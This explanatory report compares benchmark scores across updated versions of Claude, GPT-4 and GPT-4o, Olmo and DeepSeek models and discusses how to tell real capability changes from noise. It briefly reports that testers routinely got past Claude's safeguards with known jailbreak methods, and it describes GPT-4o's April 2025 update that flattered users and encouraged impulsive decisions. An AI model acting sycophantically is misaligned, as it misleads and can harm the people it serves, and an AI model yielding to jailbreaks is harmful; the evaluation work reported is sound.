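| US machine-learning engineering | 9 tasks | 46% | 57% |

The cyber gains look less impressive as counts of challenges solved. At the apprentice level, the October snapshot solved five challenges and the June snapshot four. At the non-expert level, the gap was about two challenges out of 29. On Cybench, a public set of 40 competition problems, the October snapshot solved 13 and the June snapshot 14. Differences this small could easily be chance. The clearest improvement was in exploiting vulnerabilities at the non-expert level, where the October snapshot solved 14 of 17 challenges and the June snapshot 10. Both snapshots failed all three challenges at the practitioner level or above.

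General reasoning improved far more, although the main comparison in the institutes' summary doesn't show it. The summary compares the new model's 47% with 35% for GPT-4o, the best comparison model. The June snapshot had scored 29%, so the gain between Claude snapshots was 18 points, compared with the 12-point lead over GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from two groups of tasks. The success rate rose from 30% to 87% on working out whether various activities were profitable, and from 17% to 46% on finding information in stored websites and papers.

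In software engineering, UK AISI found a gain of two points, while Anthropic reported a gain of almost 16 on SWE-bench Verified. UK AISI's figure gives equal weight to six groups of tasks, and one group was a single task on which success fell from 50% to 20%. Without that task, the average would have risen from 66% to 75%. The task was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that steals users' access keys, and a refusal would have counted as a failure, as bad code would.

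In the American machine-learning test, the model had to improve the accuracy or speed of another AI model. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% matched the best human result. The October snapshot scored 11 points higher on average than the June snapshot, but US AISI did not find the difference statistically significant. Scores on individual tasks moved in both directions, from 43% to 80% for predicting the course of Parkinson's disease and from 47% to 10% for making a language model run faster.

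The institutes also tested the model's safeguards and found that people could routinely get past them with known methods. One method that UK AISI had developed against the June snapshot worked less often on a single try against the October snapshot, but nearly always worked within five tries. A second method worked better against the October snapshot than against the June one, and a third worked worse.

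### METR's results

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, also ranked the October snapshot above the June one. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed DeepSeek's model level with the June snapshot on tasks requiring autonomous work, and below the October one. The ranking agrees with Anthropic's own agentic tests but does not give the size of the gain.

METR also measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and gave each model about eight attempts at each task (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025).

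The June snapshot had a horizon of 18.7 minutes, according to the copy of METR's data in *AI Doubling Rate*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes in METR's original estimates, which METR (2026) later revised. The horizon tripled in eight months over two releases, the first of which was the October update. These two figures do not show how much of the increase came from that update.

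### Stronger in every risk area, same safety level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards and security at each higher level. Anthropic had classed the June snapshot as ASL-2. Although the October release did not trigger the policy's full evaluation protocol, Anthropic tested the new snapshot for dangerous capabilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous software work.

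Anthropic found stronger capabilities in all three areas. The model knew more about weapons-related subjects and scored better on tests of practical skills in those subjects, did better on certain types of capture-the-flag challenge, and wrote better software on its own. None of these capabilities reached the level at which the policy requires ASL-3 safeguards, so the model stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic also considered computer use and decided that it did not change this assessment. On cyberattacks, it reasoned that a novice who needs an AI to click through a program probably lacks the other knowledge that a serious attack requires.

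Outsiders can check little of this, because the addendum gives no scores for the risk tests and does not state how close the model came to ASL-3. Some of the increase may also have come from better testing of abilities that the June snapshot already had. Anthropic writes that it used stronger elicitation methods than for earlier releases, and it attributes the gains to improvements in "training and elicitation techniques". This explanation is more plausible for cyberattacks than for software, because the two snapshots had similar results in the institutes' cyber tests under identical conditions.

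### One name for two models

After October 2024, a published score for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could refer to either of two models, which scored 33.4% and 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Programmers could tell them apart by the date in the full snapshot name, but most articles and many charts left the date out. Anthropic added "(New)" to the later model's name in its own tables. METR and the institutes called the models "old" and "new", labels that would become ambiguous once there was a third version.

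Anthropic never adopted the nickname "Claude 3.6", but it skipped that number and called its next Sonnet 3.7, which looks like a concession to the nickname. Since then the company has tended to give even modest updates their own number, such as Claude Opus 4.1 after Opus 4. Starting with the 4.6 generation, it has promised a new name for every updated version.

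## How much did GPT-4 and GPT-4o change between versions?

Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI released at least eight dated snapshots under the names GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and not all of them improved on the one before. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the MATH benchmark rose by almost nine points between January and April 2024. GPT-4o's score fell by more than seven points between August and November, in an update that OpenAI promoted as improving the model's writing.

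The best-known study of these changes covers an earlier update, from March to June 2023. It mostly measured a change in how GPT-4 answered, though many readers took it as proof that the model had become worse at mathematics.

### The prime-number test

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They gave both snapshots of each model the same prompts and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, close to zero.

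One prompt asked the model to think step by step about whether a number such as 17077 was prime. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In the revised version, from October 2023, it fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The snapshots were the same in both versions, but the numbers tested were different.

The first test used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which have factors besides 1 and themselves. The March snapshot of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June snapshot called almost everything composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither snapshot could test for primes, and that the update had changed the model's default guess from prime to composite.

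Chen and colleagues' revised test has 500 primes and 500 composites. Their breakdown of the answers gives a separate score for each half:

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The first row matches the original headline figures, and the last row is the average of the two above it. The June snapshot classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite, so it was right about half the time, no better than random guessing.

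The March snapshot's 70.4% on composites is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it called nearly all of theirs prime, because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. In the examples they give, the March snapshot handled such numbers correctly. A model that recognised these as composite and called almost all the others prime would score about 70%.

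The two teams also disagreed about the March snapshot's reasoning. Chen and colleagues inspected eight answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model listed the possible divisors and then output the conclusion that none worked, without doing any division. They accepted that the line between carrying out a procedure and only appearing to is unclear.

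### A model that stopped showing its work

Both teams found that the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer to the prime question was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to write "No" and then reason its way to "Yes", but in June it reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

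A second mathematics task gives better evidence of how GPT-4 changed. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short interval, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually produces 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10.

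Without the instruction to think step by step, the March snapshot scored 27.0% and the June snapshot 32.0%. The March snapshot's advantage had come entirely from writing out its steps, which suggests that the update changed how readily the model writes out its steps, not its ability to do arithmetic. This isn't quite proven, because the study's prompts never got the June snapshot to work through the problem properly.

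The results for code are just as easy to misread. GPT-4 got better at programming between the March and June snapshots when only the code is tested. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text around the code. The share that ran as delivered and passed fell from 52% to 10%, because the June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code. These marks are useful in a chat window but make a program fail if someone runs the whole answer.

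The other tasks gave mixed results:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts, answered through an agent program | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Visual puzzles, presented as grids of numbers | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% |
| US medical licensing questions | Accuracy | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Opinion-survey questions | Share answered | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Sensitive questions | Share answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |

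The first row is unlikely to reflect new knowledge. GPT-3.5 scored 22.8% on the same task in March, so GPT-4's 1.2% probably means it worked badly with the agent program. The last two rows record what the model was willing to answer. The medical exam is the most likely to show a real loss of ability, but the drop is about 15 questions out of 340, and the June snapshot gave much shorter answers there too.

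Scores on general benchmarks also suggest a small decline. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* list scores of 86% and 82% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 92% and 90% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 36% and 31% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The GPQA Diamond comparison is doubtful because Epoch AI wrote, in an article on progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, that it had been unable to obtain a result for the March release. The 36% may therefore come from another tester who used a different test setup, and the same could be true of the other March scores.

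Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from the dispute that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly changes its behaviour. They added that this is little help to a customer whose software has stopped working. Their reading fits the March and June snapshots well, but would be harder to apply to the GPT-4 Turbo update of April 2024.

### Seven snapshots on one harness

OpenAI itself published the most consistent set of scores, in a table that accompanies *simple-evals*, its small program for testing language models. On most tests, the program gives each model a plain instruction and no worked examples. The table begins with GPT-4 Turbo, so it cannot settle the argument about 2023.

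The last column below marks where the base model may have changed. The only evidence that the three Turbo snapshots share a base is their common name and the short intervals between them.

| Snapshot | MMLU | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | DROP | SimpleQA | Same base as the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 84.7 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 83.7 | 83.2 | n/a | First row |
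| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 64.5 | 86.6 | 81.5 | n/a | Likely, on thin evidence |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 73.4 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 24.2 | Likely, on thin evidence |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 87.2 | 49.9 | 76.6 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 39.0 | Almost certainly not |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 88.7 | 53.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 79.8 | 40.1 | Likely, on thin evidence |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 85.7 | 46.0 | 68.5 | 90.2 | 81.5 | 38.8 | Likely, on thin evidence |
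| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 90.2 | 66.3 | 82.1 | 94.5 | 79.4 | 41.6 | Probably, with mid-training in between |

In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, and in SimpleQA, it answers short factual questions. DROP tests reading comprehension that involves counting or arithmetic, and its prompt includes three worked examples.

The table doesn't cover the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, so the evidence for it has to come from other sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Turbo "smarter", but The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo* found that some early users reported gains and others obvious losses. Epoch AI's figures support Altman's claim. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, and Turbo scored 42%, according to *GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)*. However, the two models may not share a base model.

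GPT-4 Turbo's scores barely changed between the November 2023 and January 2024 versions. The April 2024 version, released eleven weeks later, scored 7.9 points higher on GPQA and 8.9 points higher on MATH. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* also reports a gain on the hardest MATH problems, from 40% for an earlier version to 47%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 update added 5.6 points on GPQA and 7.2 on MATH, so the April Turbo update was the larger improvement on these two benchmarks.

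A month later OpenAI released GPT-4o, which almost certainly had a new base model, but most of the scores hardly changed. GPQA rose by 0.6 points and MATH by 3.2, while DROP fell by 2.3. The April update had changed the scores more, so someone judging by the scores alone would guess that the new base model arrived then.

The SimpleQA score is the exception. It rose from 24.2 to 39.0 with GPT-4o, stayed between 38.8 and 40.1 through the next two snapshots, and reached only 41.6 with GPT-4.1. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, so one would expect this pattern if OpenAI changed the base model in May 2024 and kept it afterwards. In that case, GPT-4.1's much larger gains in science and mathematics would have come from its mid-training and post-training.

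### The November 2024 decline

The August and November snapshots of GPT-4o scored the same on HumanEval, but the November snapshot scored 7.1 points lower on GPQA, 7.4 lower on MATH and 3.0 lower on MMLU. On those last three tests it also scored below the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had since replaced as its flagship.

A change in the test might account for part of the seven-point fall on MATH. OpenAI switched to MATH-500, a 500-problem version drawn from the same distribution, for models "on or after o1", and it isn't clear whether that includes the November snapshot. Chance would typically move a score on 500 problems by about two points, so the switch alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

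Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of commercial models, also found a decline. According to BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s latest model may be a regression in performance*, GPT-4o's score fell from 51% to 39% on GPQA Diamond, and from 77 to 71 on the company's overall quality index. That put GPT-4o level with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheap small model. OpenAI had announced the day before that the new version wrote more naturally and worked better with uploaded files.

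Artificial Analysis also noticed that the model's speed had risen from about 80 tokens a second to 180, Digital Trends reported. New OpenAI models often run fast on launch day because few customers are using them yet, but Artificial Analysis had not seen the speed double before. It asked whether OpenAI had substituted a smaller model. If so, the two versions being compared would not share a base model.

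The SimpleQA scores are evidence against a much smaller network. Small models recall obscure facts poorly, and GPT-4o mini scored 9.5 on the test. The November snapshot scored 38.8, 1.3 points below its predecessor. OpenAI could still have compressed the network without losing much factual recall, but the scores are at least as consistent with a retrained model running on faster hardware.

Epoch AI, however, found almost no decline. *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* scored 49% on GPQA Diamond and 53% on the hardest MATH problems, and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* scored 48% and 50%. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the November snapshot scored 129, higher than August's 127 and the 128 of *GPT-4o (May 2024)*.

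The index is not precise enough to measure differences this small. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, another 2024 model, is about five points wide. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of roughly five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI had also run the three GPT-4o snapshots on different sets of benchmarks.

The disagreement over GPQA Diamond is harder to dismiss, because three testers used the same kind of question and found falls of 7, 12 and 1 points. The test software may be responsible. OpenAI's program looks for an answer in an expected form, and a model retrained to write more naturally might put a correct answer in another form. Like GPT-4 in June 2023, the model might also reason more briefly unless explicitly told to reason at length. Both would be changes in behaviour, which Epoch's results make a more likely explanation than a loss of scientific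 knowledge. Nobody has published the transcripts needed to confirm this, but whichever explanation is right, a customer who used prompts like OpenAI's would have got worse answers.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's table has no rows for GPT-4o's 2025 updates. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)* lists two scores for the January version, 27% on a programming test and 67% on a test of understanding long stories, but no index score. It gives no earlier GPT-4o result for either test, so the size of any change is unknown.

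The April 2025 update is much better documented because its problems were public. ChatGPT began to praise users' ideas, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI makes these updates by post-training. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it scores the model's responses using several reward signals, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

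People tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that a user copied into the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its later account is longer and more cautious. As an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

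The update passed nearly all of OpenAI's checks before release. It generally scored well on the company's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, which flattered them. OpenAI's safety tests mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause, and none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test and trial results and released the update.

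The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The ChatGPT menu showed the name "GPT-4o" throughout.

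OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and to explain even small updates. It also wrote that it had released "five major updates" to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but did not say whether April's was one of them. OpenAI says it tests "potentially frontier models" for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It says it publishes descriptions of its safety testing for "big new launches", but an update to an existing model might not count as either a potentially frontier model or a big new launch.

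None of this shows whether the April version was more or less capable than the one before it, because OpenAI published no scores for either. OpenAI's table of test results covers only three of the versions that ChatGPT users knew as GPT-4o. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its launch.

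## What do open-weight models show, where the base is known?

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. The old version stays available after an update, so outsiders can run the same test on both versions years later. However, developers do not always release the base model. The Olmo 3 paper (Ettinger et al.) notes that Alibaba did not release one for Qwen 3 32B.

The Allen Institute publishes every stage of training, and DeepSeek has said that for some updates it changed only the post-training. These updates greatly improved performance in competition mathematics and software work, while factual recall barely changed or fell slightly.

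### Olmo 3.1: the same run, continued

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is the simplest case because the Allen Institute only continued the reinforcement-learning run behind Olmo 3 Think, from 750 steps to 2,300, repeating the same set of problems. The extra training took 21 days and about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 8% of what the institute's 1,024-chip cluster could supply in the 56 days it took to produce the first release.

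The institute tested all its versions with the same settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The columns below show one model at successive stages of post-training.

| Test | What it measures | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Olmo 3 (750 steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 steps) | Change from 3 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
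| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 |
| OMEGA | Mathematics | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | +2.8 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −1.0 |
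| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.4 |
| AlpacaEval | Chat answers, rated by an AI judge | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |

The biggest gain was in following precise instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Preference training had raised the score on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning had erased that gain by the end of the longer run.

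Ettinger and colleagues also measured how much each score varies when the same model repeats the same test. On GPQA, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, so a 1.4-point fall is weak evidence of a real change. On PopQA, it is under 0.2 points, so the one-point fall is more likely to be a real but tiny loss of recall.

The longer run also gives some evidence on whether gains shrink as training continues. On AIME 2025, the first 750 steps added 1.8 points and the next 1,550 added 5.6, so the gain per step rose. On OMEGA, the first 750 steps added 5.4 points and the next 1,550 added only 2.8. Programming performance had stopped improving. The institute ended the run because it ran out of computing time, and it reports that performance had not fully levelled off.

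### Four models from DeepSeek's V3 base

DeepSeek trained its V3 base on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, and released it in December 2024. The company made two products from it: V3, a chat model that answers directly, and R1, which reasons at length first. It updated each of them once in the first half of 2025, releasing V3-0324 on 24 March and R1-0528 on 28 May.

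The evidence for a shared base is good for R1-0528. ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models, states that the update used the same base as R1 and improved only the post-training. People running R1 on their own machines needed to replace only the weights and one configuration file. Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) relays DeepSeek's announcement, which names the December 2024 base and credits the gains to more computing power in post-training. The evidence is weaker for V3-0324. The Chinese blog 苏米客, apparently repeating DeepSeek's release note, reports that it used the same base and that DeepSeek borrowed reinforcement-learning techniques from R1.

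Most of the scores below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA scores for the two R1 versions come from the model card, as reproduced by NVIDIA.

| Test | V3 | V3-0324 | Change | R1 | R1-0528 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 39.6 | 59.4 | +19.8 | 70.0 | 87.5 | +17.5 |
| Aider (code editing) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 57.0 | 71.6 | +14.6 |
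| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.2 | 49.2 | +10.0 | 63.5 | 73.3 | +9.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 68.4 | +9.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 | +9.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 75.9 | 81.2 | +5.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 | +1.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | n/a | n/a | n/a | 30.1 | 27.8 | −2.3 |

The AIME and LiveCodeBench rows are comparable only within each pair, because DeepSeek tested the R1 versions on the 2025 competition and a specified later edition of LiveCodeBench. GPQA scores can be roughly compared across all four models. They ranged from 59.1 to 81.0, even though the models shared one pretraining run and came out within about five months of each other.

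DeepSeek called R1-0528 a "minor version" upgrade. The upgrade cut R1's failure rate on AIME 2025 by more than half, from 30% to 12.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 update had cut the failure rate by about a quarter on both SWE-bench Verified and MATH.

The change log also lists fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) for R1-0528, which seems to conflict with the lower SimpleQA score. The results could both be right if the model declined to answer more often, because it would then make fewer false statements and also give fewer correct answers. The two SimpleQA scores alone can't show whether that happened.

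### How much of R1's gain came from longer answers?

R1 used an average of 12,000 tokens on each AIME 2025 question, and R1-0528 used 23,000. DeepSeek attributes the gain in accuracy to this deeper reasoning. It set the same 64,000-token limit for all its models, so the update made the model reason for longer without raising the limit. Roughly the reverse happened to GPT-4 in June 2023, when its answers became much shorter and its accuracy on some mathematical questions fell.

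Accuracy rose by a smaller proportion than token use. R1 used about 17,000 tokens per correct answer and R1-0528 used about 26,000, roughly 53% more. These figures are the tokens used per question divided by the share of correct answers. Some of the improvement came from using more tokens on each question, so customers who paid by the token paid for that part of it.

For the price of one R1-0528 answer, the customer could also have asked R1 twice. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would be right 91% of the time (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70), compared with 87.5% for R1-0528. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions. A second attempt also helps only if the customer can recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a programmer with a good set of tests but hard in a mathematics competition.

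The two averages can't show what share of the 17.5 points came from length. A tester could measure that only by making R1 reason for about 23,000 tokens, or cutting R1-0528 off at about 12,000, and comparing accuracy at equal length. Even then, some of the benefit might depend on both changes together, since extra tokens help only a model that uses them well. Length probably explains a large part of the gain in mathematics, but a precise percentage would be a guess.

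Models can also improve without writing longer answers. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek replaced V4.1-Flash with a version that it said finished tasks faster and wrote less. The new version scored 42.6 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, up from 36.8. DeepSeek did not state whether the two versions share a base, but they came out only five weeks apart.

### V4-Flash and the jump in agentic work

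DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens and released preview versions in April 2026. On 31 July it replaced the smaller model, V4-Flash, with a version that it said had the same architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". This description fits a post-training update better than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has published about a commercial model.

The Hugging Face page for the July version lists 304 billion parameters, compared with 284 billion for the April version. noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* suggests that the larger number includes a speculative decoder, an attached module that drafts several tokens ahead to make the model faster. If so, the main network would be the same size as before.

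The table shows seven of the nine tests in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), with the August scores for the larger V4-Pro added from DeepSeek's log.

| Test | Kind of task | Flash, April | Flash, July | Pro, April | Pro, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| CyberGym | Cybersecurity | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| DSBench-Hard | Difficult coding (DeepSeek's own test) | 25.8 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 67.2 |
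| DSBench-FullStack | Full-stack development (DeepSeek's own test) | 37.0 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Using software tools | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |
| NL2Repo | Writing a whole code repository | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |

After the update, the small model beat the April version of the large one on all nine tests. The small model's cybersecurity score almost doubled, which matters for anyone who assesses dangerous capabilities only at first release. The August Pro made similar gains, though DeepSeek did not say that it changed only that model's post-training.

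The harness may account for part of the rise. DeepSeek ran the July version's coding tests in its own harness at maximum reasoning effort, and NVIDIA's page does not state what the April version used. The April score of 7.3% on DeepSWE seems suspiciously low for a model that scored 61.8% on command-line work. The model might have been weak at long programming tasks, or it might have worked badly with the test software, as GPT-4 seems to have done in March 2023.

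The gain was smaller on an outside test, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the July version scored 50 and the April version 40. The larger V4-Pro scored 44. So there is outside evidence that the small model overtook the large one, even if the sevenfold increase on DeepSWE rests on DeepSeek's own figures.

DeepSeek's next Flash release, in August, was an experimental version of V4-Flash that could understand images. The company described its text abilities as "on par" with the July model's, although it scored 59.3 on DeepSWE, almost five points higher than the July model in the same harness. By that standard, a gain of a few points on an agentic test is not worth announcing, but most of the gains between April and July are far larger.

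DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-v4-flash" when it changed the model's post-training in July. Customers who requested that name got the April preview until 31 July, when they began getting the retrained model. In September, within six weeks of that switch, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and temporarily directed the name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture.

### V3.1, where the base changed too

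DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, followed V3-0324 and R1-0528, but DeepSeek had trained its base further. The company continued pretraining the original V3 base on long documents, using 630 billion tokens in one phase and 209 billion in another, together nearly 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. It then post-trained the result into a single model that could answer either directly or after reasoning.

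V3.1 scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek credits "post-training optimization" in its change log for the model's better performance as an agent. That may be right, but comparing V3.1 with R1-0528 can't confirm it, because two things changed between them.

Olmo 3 shows how much scores can change at this stage. Mid-training raised the 32-billion-parameter base from 48.4 to 69.7 on the institute's combined mathematics score and from 29.8 to 39.7 on its combined coding score. Training on long documents then lowered the mathematics score to 61.4 and left coding unchanged. DeepSeek's additional training also used long documents, so it may not have improved V3.1's reasoning. Still, an eight-point shift in either direction is as large as many of the gains developers attribute to post-training.

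### Which skills improve, and for how long?

Across these lineages, the largest gains came on tasks with several steps and a result that a program can check: competition problems, code that has to pass tests, and instructions with an exact format. Developers can generate such tasks in bulk and use them for reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates these skills or brings out ones the base model already had.

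Scores on short factual questions show the opposite pattern. R1-0528 lost 2.3 points on SimpleQA and Olmo 3.1 lost 1.0 on PopQA, while the GPT-4o snapshots stayed within about a point of each other on SimpleQA throughout 2024. Results on tests that mix knowledge with reasoning fall in between. V3-0324 gained 5.3 points on MMLU-Pro, probably because V3 had not learned to work through the questions. R1 already reasoned at length, and its update added only one point on the same test.

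Little evidence shows whether successive updates bring smaller gains, because developers often change the tests or the base between releases. DeepSeek's 2024 chat models are one long series. The June version raised the MATH score from 55.0% to 71.0%, and the December version raised the score on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, from 74.8% to 82.8%. The second gain was half as large in percentage points, but the two updates removed similar shares of the wrong answers, 36% and 32%. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models in September, so the two updates may not have started from the same base.

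Olmo's continued run is better evidence because the base model and the data stayed fixed. Programming levelled off early, mathematics kept improving, and instruction-following was still making large gains when the computing time ran out. A single rate of decline for gains from post-training would hide these differences between skills.

### Developers publish the updates that worked

All these gains come from versions that a developer chose to release. The Allen Institute tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), ran the later stages several times, and continued only its best reinforcement-learning run. Olmo 3.1's scores therefore show what a successful update can add rather than what an average attempt would add.

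Developers also choose which results to put first. DeepSeek's change log gives before-and-after scores for R1-0528 on four tests, all of which improved, while the fall on SimpleQA appears only in the longer table on the model card. The two sources also give different starting scores for R1 on Aider, 57.0 in the log and 53.3 on the model card, so the update added either 14.6 or 18.3 points.

Some updates mainly fix flaws rather than add capabilities. In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus primarily to stop the model from mixing Chinese and English and producing stray characters. The company said the update preserved the model's original capabilities and improved its coding and search agents, but its change log has no scores for the release. Leaving out such releases would overstate how much a typical update improves capability.

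## How can an outsider tell a real change from noise?

A language model can score differently on the same test from one day to the next without being updated, because its answers are partly random. Any test also contains only a sample of the tasks people might give the model. An outsider checking a developer's claim about an update has to rule out chance and confirm that the test stayed the same. If the developer announced nothing, the outsider must first find out whether there was an update.

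### Keeping the test the same

The joint government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good example of how to compare snapshots. US AISI and UK AISI gave every model the same number of attempts and the same message limit. They sampled at temperature 1, so each model picked tokens at random according to its own probabilities. They also set the token limit for each step to at least 4,096, which almost never cut an answer short.

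Any of these settings can change a score by itself. A model that solves a certain kind of task 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@10 of about 65%. A tester who gave the old snapshot one attempt per task and the new one ten would measure a large gain even if the two models were identical.

A change to the harness can also look like a change in the model. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so its engineers made the editing tool accept only full paths. If they had done this between tests of two snapshots, the improvement in the tool would have looked like an improvement in the second snapshot.

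Even a shared harness can favour the snapshot it was tuned for. US AISI and UK AISI warn that such tuning can produce arbitrary differences, especially small ones, between models. One remedy is to run both snapshots in two harnesses, one tuned for each. If the new snapshot scores higher in both, the tuning probably doesn't explain the gain.

Tasks can be faulty too. When Anthropic's engineers inspected failed SWE-bench attempts, they found some where the test environment was set up wrongly and others where the hidden tests rejected a working solution. A task that no model can pass lowers both scores equally, so it can't create a false gain. But a flaw that affects only one snapshot can distort the comparison, as happened when GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code in June 2023.

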